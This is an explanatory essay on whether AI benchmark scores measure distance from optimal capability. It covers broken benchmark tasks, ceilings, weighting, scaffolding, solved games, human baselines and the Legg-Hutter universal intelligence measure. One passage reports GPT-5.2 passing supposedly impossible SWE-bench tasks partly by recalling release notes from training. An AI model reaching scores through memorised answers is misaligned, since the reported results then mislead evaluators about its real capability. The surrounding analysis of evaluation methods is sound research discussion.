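# Is distance from optimal capability a well-defined quantity for AI evaluations?

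## What a distance from optimal capability would be

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. A task can be a single question, a software bug to fix or a game to finish, and the score is usually a percentage. Because these scores look like exam marks, readers naturally take a score of 80% to mean that the best possible performance is 20 points away. The question is whether that inference is ever right, for one benchmark or for AI capability as a whole.

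It fails for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks with software agents and experienced engineers, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% are broken. Some tests reject correct programs because they check for details that the instructions never mention, while others let incomplete programs pass. The 20 points between the record and 100% therefore don't measure the room left for improvement. The record is also suspiciously high, because a system that passed every sound task and no others would score about 70%. At least ten points of the record must come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

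An older benchmark of the same kind, SWE-bench Verified, allows a rough correction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently. They found that flaws made 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible. If all 82 were impossible, the highest score a model could legitimately earn would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time, 80.9%, would be less than three points below the maximum instead of nineteen. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in at least one case using release notes it remembered from training, so the corrected maximum is also uncertain.

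### Optimum, ceiling and saturation

The phrase "top score" can mean either the optimum or the ceiling. The optimum is the best score any system could reach on a task under stated limits on time, computation and information. The ceiling is the number an evaluator uses as the top of a scale, which may differ from the optimum. The gap to the optimum, or headroom, is the optimum minus the score a system reaches.

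Full marks on ARC-AGI-3 do not require optimal play. The benchmark is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores a system by how few actions it needs compared with people. Full marks were originally set by the second-best human player on each level. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, which changed the standard for full marks but not the games. ARC Prize wants a baseline "grounded in real play, not theoretical speed-runs". By November 2026 its results table listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. GPT-6.2's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so a system can score 100% and still be an unknown distance from the optimum.

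A third idea is saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it is no longer useful for telling them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread among the top five models with the noise in their scores on 60 benchmarks, and found nearly half saturated. It used the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated while the top scores are still far from the optimum.

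### The formula and its four conditions

To get from single tasks to an overall distance, an evaluator has to add gaps up. For a model $m$, the general form is

$$G(m) = \sum_i w_i \,\bigl(s_i^{*} - s_i(m)\bigr)$$

where $s_i(m)$ is the model's score on task $i$, $s_i^{*}$ is the optimum on that task, and $w_i$ is the weight that says how much the task counts. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Together they form the task measure. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes multi-task benchmarks in nearly the same way, as a weighted sum of a model's average errors, but without subtracting an optimum.

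That omission does no harm to a ranking. When one subtracts one model's $G$ from another's, the optima cancel, so a leaderboard can order models without anyone knowing what perfect performance would be. Claims about the room left, or about a model having closed half the gap, are different: they need the optimum. Four conditions have to hold before the sum means anything:

1. Each task has an optimum under stated limits on resources.
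2. Someone knows that optimum, or can at least bound it.
3. Gaps on different tasks share a unit.
4. The evaluator can justify the weights.

Any score that cannot exceed 100% has some highest attainable value, but it is harder to state the limits that determine that value. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) defines the best attainable score relative to the information a system may use and the actions it may take. Widening either can raise the optimum but never lower it. For example, given the same knowledge of market conditions, an investment agent that may only switch between two portfolios has a lower optimum than one that may set every holding separately. ARC Prize encountered the effect of limited information in its games. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blind, and that choice could rule out finishing in the minimum number of actions, however well they played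 afterwards. Someone seeing that level for the first time therefore cannot reliably reach the optimum for someone who already knows it.

Knowing the optimum is harder. Engineers sometimes know it, as with the Carnot limit on the efficiency of heat engines and the Shannon limit on reliable communication over a noisy channel. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, point out that a communication scheme within 0.0045 decibels of the Shannon limit is nearly optimal, however well humans perform. They also cite moose in a Michigan park whose diet is close to the mathematical optimum. For tasks that systems learn from data, a limit exists in principle (the Bayes risk, the error that even a perfect predictor would make), but researchers can rarely calculate it, so they compare systems with people instead.

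Agreement between human raters can understate the best achievable performance. In automated essay scoring, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) finds that modern models often exceed the agreement between two human raters but remain below the theoretical maximum. Where the exact optimum is unknown, a bound can help. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a benchmark for recognising emotions in text, is irreducible, so models have less room to improve than their scores suggest.

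Wrong answer keys cause a different problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of the labels in a benchmark of scanned documents are wrong. A system that always gave the correct category would score around 89.5%. The best published result is 98.8%, so that model must be reproducing most of the mistakes. It is almost at the optimum if the optimum means matching the answer key, but it scores about 9 points higher than a system that sorted every document correctly.

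Whether gaps share a unit depends on the kind of scale the scores lie on. Temperature is the usual illustration:

- On an ordinal scale only the order counts: cold, warm, hot.
- On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only the point where water freezes.
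- On a ratio scale, such as kelvins, zero means none at all, and "twice as much" makes sense.

A distance from an optimum needs an interval scale but not a ratio scale. Water at 60 °C is 40 degrees short of boiling, and water at 20 °C is 80 degrees short, which is twice as far. In Fahrenheit the gaps are 72 and 144 degrees, so the second is still twice the first. A scale that only ranks temperatures as "cold, warm, hot" doesn't show how much larger one gap is than another.

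Benchmark scores are an interval scale when they count completed tasks, but they may not be one when they are read as amounts of capability. The scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) squares the ratio of human actions to system actions, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the marks instead of half. The foundation squared the ratio to penalise inefficient play more heavily, and this choice widens the gap to full marks from 0.50 to 0.75 for the same play.

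The evaluator also chooses the weights. ARC Prize weights the five levels of a game from 1/15 up to 5/15, reasoning that the early levels are easy and can sometimes be passed by luck. Most evaluators choose equal weights by taking an average, which, as Jo and Wilson (2026) note in *Position*, treats all questions as equally informative about capability.

### A worked example

Suppose two models are evaluated on three tasks, each with an optimum of 1. The table gives each model's gap to the optimum on each task and its overall gap under two task measures.

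| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Model Y | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Which model is nearer the optimum depends on how the tasks are weighted. Y is nearer with equal weights, but X is nearer if task 1 counts for more than about 45% of the total and tasks 2 and 3 share the rest equally.

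Changing the scoring rule can also reverse the ranking. If we keep the weights equal but square the scores on task 1, as ARC Prize squares its ratios, X's gap on that task grows from 0.05 to 0.0975 and Y's from 0.20 to 0.36. The overall gaps become 0.366 for X and 0.370 for Y, so X is now slightly ahead.

To rank no lower than a rival under all weights, a model must do at least as well on every task, because an evaluator could put all the weight on a task where the rival does better. Even then, the size of the lead depends on the weights. Suppose a model Z has gaps of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.10. It beats X on every task, but its lead is 0.24 with equal weights, 0.10 with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and anywhere from 0.01 to 0.50 across all possible weights.

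Real leaderboards are about as sensitive to benchmark weights as the toy example. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for six benchmarks. The top model changed in 12% of cases when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when they varied widely. Removing one benchmark that largely duplicated another moved the top model to fourth place.

### A task's optimum and a model's own best

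A model can also score below the optimum because the evaluator prompted or equipped it badly. The gap then has two parts. The first is between the measured score and the best score this model could get with better instructions, tools or computing time. The second is between that score and the best score any system could get.

The part of the distance that comes from the test setup can be very large. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and as much as 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48%, so GPT-5.6 Sol was about 35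 points behind without the changes and about 10 points behind with them.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether the software surrounding a model matters less as models improve. The choice of software changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Contrary to Starace's prediction before the test, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured software on the harder questions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models far more text to work with than evaluators usually allow, across seven benchmarks. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with one small fixed budget can understate their capability by a growing amount. The paper recommends reporting capability as a curve over computing effort.

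*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence from performance, and a failure of performance does not prove a lack of competence. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how the evaluator elicited the performance is really a claim about a testing configuration. More testing cannot fully settle what a model is capable of. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) considers only changes to the text a model receives, and even then the model's best score is generally unobservable. A prompt that raises the score proves that there was at least that much room for improvement, but another prompt might raise it further.

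### Where an overall number might come from

The most modest answer measures distance only on single tasks, where a proof or calculation can sometimes establish the optimum. A far more ambitious answer is a universal measure, which covers all computable tasks and gives simpler ones more weight. Epoch AI, a research group, fits one capability scale to many benchmarks with a model like item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together. Others would use prediction loss, a language model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, because the unpredictability of the text sets a minimum for it. Sceptics think such numbers can at best rank models, and that equal differences in score need not represent equal differences in any underlying quantity.

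## The case that the distance is well defined for single tasks

The distance from optimal capability is well defined for games and planning problems whose best possible result has been proved. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved the same of checkers. Nobody has solved chess from its opening position, but programmers have worked backwards from checkmate and tabulated the result of best play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. An evaluator can give a system 1,000 of those positions and count how often it throws away a win or a draw. If it does so 30 times, it scores 97%, three percentage points below a maximum that no later discovery can change.

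Poker is harder to score this way, because the players hide their cards and good play has to be partly random. Game theorists use a quantity called exploitability instead. In a two-player game where one side's winnings are the other's losses, each player has some strategy that guarantees a certain average result, $v$, against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy $\sigma$ is how far it falls below that guarantee against the opponent best equipped to beat it:

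$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

Here $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is the average amount that $\sigma$ wins against the strategy $\tau$. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is zero. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of 0.25 stakes per round. No other reply earns more, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero, and no opponent can beat them in the long run.

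The best-known result of this kind concerns heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and colleagues described a strategy that loses an average of at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand to a perfect adversary. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. Luck would hide a loss of 0.986 thousandths even over about 61 million hands, which is what someone would play in seventy years at 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day. The unit is money per hand and zero means unbeatable, so it makes sense to call one program twice as far from the optimum as another.

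This distance applies only to the worst case, though. An unbeatable strategy can win less from a weak player than a strategy designed to exploit that player's habits, so the best strategy against a perfect opponent differs from the best one against particular opponents. With three or more players, the strategy is no longer guaranteed not to lose on average, because two players can hurt a third without meaning to.

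When an optimisation problem is too hard to solve exactly, it is often possible to calculate a bound on the optimum, which is nearly as useful. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. Mathematicians relax the rules, for example by allowing routes that break into separate loops, to make the problem easier to solve. The shortest route under the relaxed rules can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. If a planner's tour is 1,020 km and the bound is 1,000 km, the tour is at most 20 km too long, even if nobody knows the optimum. For a test problem with 1,904,711 places around the world, the best known tour is provably within 0.05% of the shortest.

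### Atari games and the optimality gap

Most benchmarks have no such proof, so evaluators choose a number to treat as the top score. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, have done this for years with old Atari video games. Because points aren't comparable across games, they rescale each game's scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

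Averaging the rescaled scores creates a problem, because one spectacular game can dominate. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, re-examined scored more than 50 times the human level on a James Bond game. They recommended several sturdier summaries, one of which they named the optimality gap. With one score $x_m$ for each of $M$ games and a chosen top $\gamma$, it is

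$$\text{gap}(\gamma) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max(0,\; \gamma - x_m)$$

Only shortfalls count, so a high score in one game can't make up for a poor one elsewhere. Suppose a system scores 0.5, 0.8 and 5.0 on three games. The plain average is 2.1, which looks like twice human ability. With the top set at 1, the shortfalls are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and their average, the gap, is 0.23. With the top set at 2, the shortfalls are 1.5, 1.2 and 0, and the gap is 0.90. Even as a share of the top, the gap for the same system nearly doubles, from 23% to 45%.

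The name is therefore a little misleading. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a top of 1 assumes that improvements beyond it are not very important, as when the goal is to match people. When nobody has a preferred target, they suggest plotting the gap for a range of tops, which gives a curve instead of a single distance.

For a set of simulated robot tasks, the maximum score of 1,000 points can serve as the top. The optimality gap is then 1 minus the average score, expressed as a fraction of that maximum. This is closer to a distance from optimal performance, but the maximum can still be higher than any robot could score. For example, a robot that earns points for running fast and starts from rest cannot collect full points at every step.

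Average human play on Atari is far from the optimum. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff et al., 2019) compared the usual human reference scores, which some papers had called "expert", with human world records. In Breakout the reference is about 30 points and the record is 864. In Montezuma's Revenge the reference is below 5,000 and the record is above 1.2 million. A program that reached "human level" in Breakout would have covered about a thirtieth of the distance from random play to the record.

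World records are not an automatic replacement, however. Agarwal and colleagues left them out of their main results because people had set them over many hours of play, while the programs had 30 minutes per game. In a game where points accumulate without end, it may be impossible to match a six-hour record in half an hour. The record then overstates the optimum for the short game, and the average human score understates it. The right number is the best possible score in half an hour, which nobody has worked out for most of these games.

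### What the ceilings in OWE-Bench mean

A newer benchmark has several kinds of ceiling at once. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, collected 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and working out which faults caused an earthquake. An AI agent has between 4 and 18 hours for each. It gets a working starting solution to improve, and the final grade depends on cases that the agent never sees. There is no pass mark. Every task has a baseline, $b$, which is the score of the untouched starting solution, and a ceiling, $c$, which is an estimate of what current technology could attain. A raw score $r$ becomes

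$$\frac{r-b}{c-b}$$

and anything below 0 or above 1 is cut off at those limits. The 26 ceilings come from very different places.

| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example | Could a system do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Every chess puzzle solved | No |
| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | The fastest a graphics chip could run a calculation | Slightly: full marks need only 95% of the gap to the bound |
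| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | A concrete structure 0.37% cheaper than the best known design | Possibly |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Most forecasting tasks | Possibly |
| Task author's target | 2 | | Possibly |

Only the first row resembles the solved games, and even there the ceiling may be higher than the optimum. In the chess task, the agent has to teach tactics to a small language model within a fixed computing budget. A perfect score is exactly defined as solving every puzzle, but perhaps no amount of skill could get the model to do that on that budget.

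Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, at 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 44.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 41.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 41.2%. The lowest average was 1.1%. One of the 112 attempts at the aircraft design reached the ceiling.

Fable, the leader, scores 54.6%, and part of the remaining 45.4 points is due to inconsistency between its attempts. Taking the best of its eight attempts on every task raises its average to 68.3%, so 13.7 of the 45.4 points are within what the model has already shown it can do, and 31.7 are beyond that. An agent could not gain all 13.7 points in practice, because choosing the best attempt requires the hidden grades.

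Time changes the distance as well. With an eighth of the normal time limit or less, GPT-6 Astra beats Fable by 5 to 7 points, but with the full limit Fable is about 10 points ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft when the evaluators told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although most of its eight-hour runs finished within four. Its four-hour score was partly a result of stopping early. The choice of test cases changes scores by a similar amount. The three strongest models compared this way would have averaged 64% instead of 48% if they had been graded on the cases they were given to work with.

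The selection of tasks also guaranteed some distance. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a leading model, averaged over three attempts, got two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. They say the low scores partly result from how they built the benchmark. A wide gap on OWE-Bench is therefore weak evidence of a wide gap in engineering generally.

A single result depends on where the ceiling is set. Suppose a system scores 60 on a task with a baseline of 20. If the ceiling is 100, its result is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50%. If the ceiling is 180, its result is (60 − 20)/(180 − 20), or 25%. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 180 after finding a better reference solution would therefore halve the system's result without a new test. The baseline also affects the result. With a ceiling of 100 and a baseline of 40, a score of 60 would give a result of 33%.

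A wrong estimate of a ceiling of this kind can change a ranking. Optima cancel out when plain gaps are compared, but here the ceiling is also in the denominator, so a higher ceiling shrinks every difference on that task, just as a smaller weight would. For example, if two tasks each have a baseline of 20 and a ceiling of 100, model P's raw scores of 60 and 40 become 50% and 25%, and model Q's raw scores of 40 and 56 become 25% and 45%. P has the higher average, 37.5% to 35%. If the first task's ceiling rises to 180, P's average drops to 25% and Q's to 28.75%, which puts Q ahead.

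Cole and colleagues warn that some of their ceilings may be out of reach and that systems may exceed others. They say the scores "compare remaining room for improvement only roughly" and are not percentages of human capability. The warning is justified, because a score of 50% means that half of a known quantity is missing when a task has an exact answer, but only that the system is halfway to a level the author thought reasonable when the author picked the target. Capping scores at 100% then hides evidence that a target was too low.

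### Two believed optima that were wrong

When nobody can calculate the optimum, people often rely on expert opinion instead of proof. Two results from autumn 2026 show that expert opinion can be far off in either direction.

The first concerns the Fourier transform, which converts $n$ samples of a signal into the strengths of $n$ frequencies. Phones, MRI scanners and audio software all use it. Computing it directly from the definition takes about $n^2$ steps. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about $n \log n$, where the logarithm is to base 2. For six decades nobody improved on that by more than a constant factor. Whether the logarithm was necessary was a long-standing open question, according to Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, although textbooks might suggest it was more settled. Specialists had a firmer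 belief about the related problem of multiplying two $n$-digit numbers. Harvey (2026), who helped find the algorithm that does this in about $n \log n$ steps, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that specialists widely believed this was optimal.

In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that very slightly beat $n \log n$ for both problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that the new running time has the logarithm raised to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". He knew of no direct practical use for the improvement.

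The result of 24 November was much larger. OpenAI proved upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform in the standard linear-circuit model, in which a computation is a network of gates and each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available. As Maier explains, any such circuit for the transform needs at least a constant times $n\sqrt{\log n}$ gates, while $n(\log n)^{1/2+\epsilon}$ gates are enough for any $\epsilon > 0$. The two bounds nearly match, and the FFT's gate count is well above both.

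For a signal of $n = 2^{20}$ samples (about a million), the FFT's $n \log n$ comes to roughly 21 million operations and $n\sqrt{\log n}$ to roughly 4.7 million, ignoring constant factors. If efficiency is the optimal cost divided by the actual cost, an evaluator who took $n \log n$ as the optimum in September would have scored the FFT at 100%. In November the score would have dropped to about 22%, although the algorithm had not changed. The error grows with the size of the signal, since the ratio between the two costs is $\sqrt{\log n}$.

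In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that the logarithm in $n \log n$ is necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than one in absolute value. His theorem still holds, but it gives the optimum only under that restriction, which the new circuits don't obey. The linear-circuit model also ignores memory use, data movement and the work of preparing huge, numerically delicate constants. Maier expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT. The best attainable time for the task "compute this transform quickly on a real phone" is a different number, which can't be read off the theorem.

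The second result went the other way. Two $n \times n$ tables of numbers can be multiplied in about $n^{\omega}$ steps, and computer scientists have been trying to determine the exponent $\omega$ since Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that it is below 3. It can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has $n^2$ entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that $\omega$ was exactly 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that $\omega$ is 9/4, with a lower bound that matches the algorithm it had published in October.

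An evaluator who had trusted those colleagues would have seen room for improvement where none exists. For tables with 10,000 rows, $n^{9/4}$ is ten times $n^2$, again ignoring constants, so an optimal algorithm would have looked ten times too slow. Researchers could have spent years trying to close that gap. With the Fourier transform, by contrast, belief in the old bound hid real room for improvement.

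Both stories also support the idea that distance from the optimum is well defined on a single task. The optimum in each model was a definite number that mathematicians and machines could find, even though people's knowledge of it had been faulty. An algorithm on its own shows only that the optimum is at least that good. To trust that a record is the optimum, we also need a proof that nothing can do better.

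### People as a stand-in for the optimum

Where there is neither a proof nor a bound, evaluators usually use human performance instead, but they have to choose which people to compare against. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that human performance covers a wide range compared with everything below it. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people chose to compete, so the full human range must be wider.

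The history of game-playing programs supports the same view. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Checkers programs took about four decades to go from challenging a respectable amateur to beating a top player. A chess program rated 2300 plays far better than most people but is 500 points below the champion, so whether it is at "human level" depends on which human it is compared with.

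Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has defended the opposite view, in which everyone from the village idiot to Einstein occupies a narrow band on a much longer scale. If he is right, it hardly matters which person an evaluator uses, because the optimum is so far above all of them. The historical evidence can't settle this because it measures the width of the human range in years of engineering effort, and a year of chess programming in 1970 involved a very different amount of effort from a year of AI development now. Nearly all the well-documented cases are board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges. It also deliberately limits its argument to levels up to the top of the human range, but measuring distance from optimal capability requires knowing what lies above that.

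There are reasons to think that human performance is no limit for machines, although this debate often just assumes it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems working together are counted. Computers can run faster, hold more in working memory, copy a trained system exactly and share what one copy has learned with all the others. None of these advantages obviously stops at the human level, and all of them grow with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues expect the limits to come instead from physics, the theory of computation and diminishing returns on computing power.

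The argument is persuasive about capability in general, but it doesn't apply to every task. An adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly or copy an address without mistakes, and no machine will ever do either better. In chess, the human champion isn't the optimum, since programs now play far better than any person, and sixty years of human work on the Fourier transform left a large improvement undiscovered. Evaluators have to check for each task whether the best human score is also the best possible score, and this requires the knowledge of the optimum that the human score was meant to replace.

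Human scores also change over time. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable with better technology, education and textbooks, which makes the human threshold "a moving target". In the extreme case, the idea of a human limit loses its meaning, because people could reach superhuman performance on any task by first building a superintelligent machine and asking it to do the work.

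To rule that out, the paper fixes the tools and the time. Superintelligence must, at a minimum, outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. The standard is extremely high and nobody could run the experiment, but it has the right form. An evaluator who reports that a system is "at human level" on a task should say which people it was compared with, how many there were, how long they had and what software they could use. A graduate student with a search engine is a different reference point from one with a current AI agent, and the second will have changed by next year.

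The optimal score on a task is more stable than the human score. Fixing the limits on time, tools and information also fixes the optimum, and after that only people's estimates of it change, as they did for the Fourier transform. The human score can rise every year without anyone learning anything new about the optimum.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no fixed human score. A system would qualify as superintelligent if it did as well alone as with a large group of people, because the people would then add nothing. They set this aside as a considerably higher bar, since people working with powerful AI might keep contributing for a long time. The definition would provide a clever test of whether human help still matters on a given task, but little information about the distance from the optimum. If a system scores 60 with or without human help, a better system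 could still score higher, and neither score shows how much higher.

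## The case for a universal measure over all tasks

A measure that covered every possible task would need no human reference group and no choice of benchmarks. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed one in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted an absolute scale, so they rejected IQ as a model, because it only places a person relative to a population, and the population of machines keeps changing. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, an idea they distilled from the many definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had offered.

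In their framework an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and rewards. In a chess environment, the agent sends moves, sees the board and earns a reward for winning. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a computer program could simulate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent $\pi$ then has the score

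$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where $E$ is the set of environments and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. This is a weighted sum of scores, like a benchmark average, but a formula supplies the task measure.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition needs a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Choosing the machine amounts to choosing the language.

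Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, so some have to count more. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, which they think intelligence tests already reward. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

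In easy cases the measure ranks agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and the machine can do nothing else. A crude learning program, which keeps a table of the actions that have led to reward after each observation, scores higher because many environments are regular enough for this to work. Its score rises further if it also remembers the previous step or plans one step ahead. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the scale is biased towards simple environments. The score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

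### AIXI and the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This maximises the same sum that defines the score, so the distance of an agent $\pi$ from the optimum is $\Upsilon(\text{AIXI}) - \Upsilon(\pi)$.

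An agent's distance from AIXI is smaller than the weighted sum of its gaps from the best possible reward on each task. Suppose there are two equally weighted environments. In one, pressing the left button first earns a reward of 1 and pressing the right button first earns nothing. In the other, the buttons are swapped. The best possible reward in each is 1, but an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, including AIXI, can average only 0.5. The weighted sum of the gaps includes this unavoidable loss of 0.5 for every agent, while the distance from AIXI leaves it out.

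*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under weak technical conditions, any weighted measure of this kind equals, up to a constant factor, the expected reward in one particular environment. Roughly, that environment chooses one of the others at random and then behaves like it. So the universal measure is formally a single task with a single optimum, much like a solved game.

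But nobody can calculate that optimum. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would have to know which shorter programs eventually stop, and no general procedure can determine that. AIXI also has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their measure, arguing that a rat with human-level learning would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But the best score a machine with limited computing power can reach may be far below AIXI's. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing its early moves in a table, but with four possible observations per step, a table for 20 steps would need more than a trillion entries.

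### How a change of reference machine reverses the scores

Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change how agents compare, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter show how large it can be. They use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, and construct a prior (the set of weights an agent starts with) that they call dogmatic.

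1. Choose any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action in every situation.
2. Construct an environment that behaves just like the original weighted mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy. At the first departure the reward drops to zero and stays there for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
3. Change the reference machine so that this environment has a very short program and therefore most of the weight. All the other environments keep some weight, so the new machine is still universal.
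4. Run AIXI with the new weights. While it obeys the policy, the punishing environment and the original mixture produce the same observations, so AIXI never gets any evidence that the threat is empty.

For example, the punishing environment might have about 99% of the weight and everything else about 1%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward for disobeying is at most about 0.01. AIXI will obey as long as the expected reward for following the policy is higher than that, even if another policy would actually earn 0.9.

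If the chosen policy is terrible, an AIXI built with these weights scores close to the minimum on the original scale. We can also keep the original AIXI and change the scale. If 99% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while the best agent scores at least 0.99. The same behaviour that was optimal on the old scale is now at least 0.98 away from the optimum. On a suitable machine, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

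The same freedom does little harm in data compression. One universal machine can run another's programs once it has a translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the shortest description of a file grows by at most 1,000 bits, which hardly matters for a file that compresses to a billion bits. In the intelligence measure, program length is an exponent, so even 10 extra bits can divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Mistaken expectations are also easier to correct in prediction than in action, because a forecaster sees what happened even when the forecast was wrong. An agent learns only about the actions it tries, so if it expects the alternative to lead to hell, it never tries it and never finds out whether that expectation was right.

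Requiring short translators between acceptable machines would not rule out the dogmatic machine in the 99% example. That machine needs only seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs, and a translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, which is short for "do nothing". As Leike and Hutter point out, the requirement also presupposes an original machine, which someone would have to choose.

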